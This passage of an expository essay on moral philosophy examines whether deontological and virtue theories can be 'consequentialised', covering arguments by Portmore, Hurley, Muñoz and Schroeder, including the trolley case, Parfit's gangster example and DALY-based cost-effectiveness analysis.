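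Stephen Emet and Christopher Howard (not the Howard who proposed first-personal outcomes) think this is the wrong explanation. In Howard's example, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The reason not to kill seems to be about the sixth person, whom you have no right to use. An explanation that starts from your preferences makes it sound as if you just want to avoid being a killer.

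Portmore replies that a reason can come from the victim through a preference we ought to have. Because we owe people respect, we ought to prefer not to treat them as mere means. Killing the sixth person therefore ranks lower, which makes it wrong. To show that this preference isn't about keeping your own hands clean, he imagines that you have given one man two doses of a slow poison, while Yasmin has given two other men one dose each. A single dose is fatal, and you then get enough antidote to counteract two doses. If you wanted clean hands, you would save your own victim. Portmore's theory can imply that you should save Yasmin's two victims instead because, like the man who set the bomb, you have already treated your own victim as a mere means.

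This is a good answer to the charge of self-indulgence, but a Kantian can still ask what the step about preferences adds, when we could go straight from respect to the wrongness of killing. Portmore answers that it makes the theory simpler. Someone who breaks a trivial promise to save a life should feel some regret, and even believers in strict rules can explain that only by counting promise-keeping among our aims. Once we have such aims and their weights, he argues, we don't need separate rules. This approach requires giving up Kant's claim that people have a worth nothing else can outweigh, which Portmore rejects. An absolutist could keep the claim's practical effect by giving the corresponding aim lexical priority, but would lose the flexibility that makes Portmore's version attractive.

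### Translating in the other direction

Peterson's asymmetry argument relied on the claim that non-consequentialist theories can't account for the fundamental importance of consequences. If those theories can be translated into consequentialist ones but not the reverse, that might be a reason to prefer consequentialism.

But philosophers have also found ways to translate in the other direction. *Going Algorithmic* describes Portmore's recipe for "Kantianising" utilitarianism, in which an act treats humanity as an end exactly when it gives equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximising total utility. The new theory permits and forbids the same acts as utilitarianism, but it explains those verdicts by respect for humanity. Benjamin Sachs suggests a cruder method, a list of commandments with one entry for every verdict, such as "Don't kill Jones." Shelly Kagan compared such a list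 to a shopping list, and it is hard to see it as a moral theory.

Baumann improves on the list with Ross's idea that we have several "prima facie" duties, each of which binds us unless another outweighs it. Suppose the aid worker has a duty not to lie and a duty to help people, and the duty to help outweighs the duty not to lie once lying would let her reach more than thirty extra people. Weighing these duties then leads to the same verdicts as the formula with k = 30.

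Hurley's method ranks acts instead of outcomes. If a consequentialist thinks something makes an outcome better, we treat it as making the act better, and we say that people ought to do the best act. A Kantian can agree that it is always right to do what is best in this sense.

These methods don't work for every theory. Baumann imagines a theory on which acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, and which specifies who those people are. This theory can't match the verdicts of utilitarianism, which would sometimes require the chosen people to suffer for others. Translating one theory into another requires a flexible principle, such as respect for humanity, and consequentialisers rely on the same flexibility in the word "best".

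Peterson might reply that the Kantian version gets the verdicts right without making consequences *fundamentally* important. That is true, but a consequentialised rule against lying isn't fundamental either, because it makes lying wrong only because of where its outcome ranks. So translation works in both directions if it only has to match verdicts, and in neither if it must also preserve what each theory treats as fundamental.

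Sachs adds that rule-followers can adopt a consequentialiser's ranking. They can agree that bringing about the top-ranked outcome is always permissible and still hold that the rule explains why that outcome ranks highest. To resist this, an earnest consequentialiser has to insist that the ranking is what makes acts right, which brings the dispute back to Ross.

### Killing, letting die and the compelling idea

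Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that earnest consequentialisers undermine their own starting point. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. A consequentialiser who wants to forbid pushing him can't justify this by the effects, since one death is better than five, so the badness must be in the killing itself. Muñoz's argument then has two premises.

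1. The idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing an outcome.
2. If killing one person to save five is worse than letting one die to save five, then acting is something more than producing an outcome.

To support the first premise, Muñoz compares actions with beliefs. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, believing it might have the best results, but it doesn't follow that you should, because a belief is supposed to fit the facts. If some actions are also responses to facts, such as a promise you made or a right somebody has, those facts could make it wrong to produce the best outcome.

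For the second premise, Muñoz imagines a villain who can make people disappear without moving. In one case, he makes one person disappear because otherwise five others will. In another, all six are about to disappear, and he saves the five because he can't also save the one. The effects are the same in both cases, so if the killing in the first case is worse, something other than its effects must make it worse.

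A consequentialiser can reply that the first act produces a killing and the second doesn't. But this assumes that the two acts already differ, and that difference needs an explanation. Muñoz concludes that we have to give up either the compelling idea or the common-sense verdicts.

The argument works best against people who think that only outcomes could matter to what we should do. Portmore starts instead from the idea that we should do whatever best achieves the aims we ought to have, which can include not killing. Muñoz can still ask why every reason has to be an aim. Pragmatic consequentialisers can ignore the dispute, since a theorist can record "he killed someone" as part of an outcome without adopting a theory of action.

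### The gangster who pays for his coffee

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that a consequentialised theory can at least keep the original theory's verdicts. Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, denies this for Kantian ethics and Aristotle's virtue ethics. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee, but not because he owes the money. If the gangster learned that the security camera was broken, he might not pay.

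On Hurley's reading, Kant would say that such a person does the right thing but doesn't act as duty requires, because he doesn't act out of respect for the moral law. Aristotle likewise distinguishes doing what is just from acting justly. If the outcome includes only the fact that the customer paid, the gangster and an honest customer get the same score, which leaves out the judgment that the gangster didn't act as duty requires.

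We could add the customer's reasons to the outcome and rank "pays because he owes it" above "pays because of the camera", which restores the verdict. But Hurley objects that the ranking now contains the whole Kantian theory, so "bring about the best outcome" just means "act rightly, for the right reasons". He concludes that consequentialisers must either fail to reproduce some verdicts or end up with a theory that isn't consequentialist in any substantial sense.

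One might answer that the second verdict is about the gangster's character, not his act. Hurley compares the act to a true belief held for bad reasons, where we fault the belief itself because it falls short of knowledge. Not all scholars read Kant this way, but Hurley's argument requires only that the reading be plausible. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a Kantian's preferences have no utility function. Reasons for acting can be part of an outcome, and the function can represent her preferences without being a rival moral theory.

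Hurley makes a related argument in *Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2024). Whenever I keep a promise, I bring it about that I have kept it, but it doesn't follow that the value of this outcome justifies keeping the promise. Cummiskey, reviewing the book in *Utilitas* (March 2026), finds this a convincing reply to consequentialisers such as Dreier and Portmore, but not to consequentialism in general. Hurley assumes from the start that consequentialism is unacceptable. Later he calls consequentialist reasons "the wrong kind" without giving an account of the right kind, which Cummiskey considers question-begging. Cummiskey also points out that consequentialists since Mill have distinguished what makes an act right from how people should make decisions, so they can want people to be honest without calculating the benefits each time.

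### When a convenient tool sets the default

Most of these objections don't apply to the pragmatic use, because it involves the weakest claim. But Schroeder warns that a consequentialist model can change how people think about a theory that isn't consequentialist.

Part of the problem is that we lose distinctions when we use a single number. Suppose the aid worker could reach forty people honestly. We can compare two alternatives open to her.

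| What she does | People helped | Lies | Utility with k = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes the full honest trip | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Stops slightly early | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Lies at the checkpoint | 69 | 1 | 39 |

The function gives stopping early and lying the same score. But the lie is wrong even though it does more good than the honest trip, while stopping early is just a little lazy. Schroeder calls acts like the lie "better-but-wrong". Another example is a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Such acts may call for a different kind of blame or forgiveness from ordinary failures to do enough. We can still find them by recording good done and rules broken separately, but people who have a single score are less likely to look for them.

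The model can also raise questions that a theory's supporters would reject. Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask how a deontologist ranks an act that has a 50% chance of fulfilling a duty and a 50% chance of being morally neutral. Schroeder replies that some Kantians judge an act by its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts. On that view, the maxim settles whether the agent has done her duty, so there is no probability to put into the calculation.

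Schroeder's main practical example is cost-effectiveness analysis, which economists use to compare how much good different policies do for the money. In health, they often measure the good in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. Suppose two programmes cost the same. One gives 1,000 extra healthy years to people who would otherwise live to 80, and the other gives 950 to people who would otherwise die at 40. The first ranks higher if we simply add up the years, but many people would choose the second.

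An economist can fix this by giving more weight to people who are worse off. But in a major 1996 article on DALYs, Christopher Murray proposed adjusting the measure only for values that many people hold after deliberation and for persuasive reasons. He cited plenty of evidence that most people care about how health is distributed, but the evidence conflicted on details such as how much extra weight to give the worse off, so he left distribution out. Officials often rely on such figures without knowing what the figures omit. Schroeder urges economists to make a special effort to include distribution, even if it complicates the mathematics, instead of waiting for everyone to agree.
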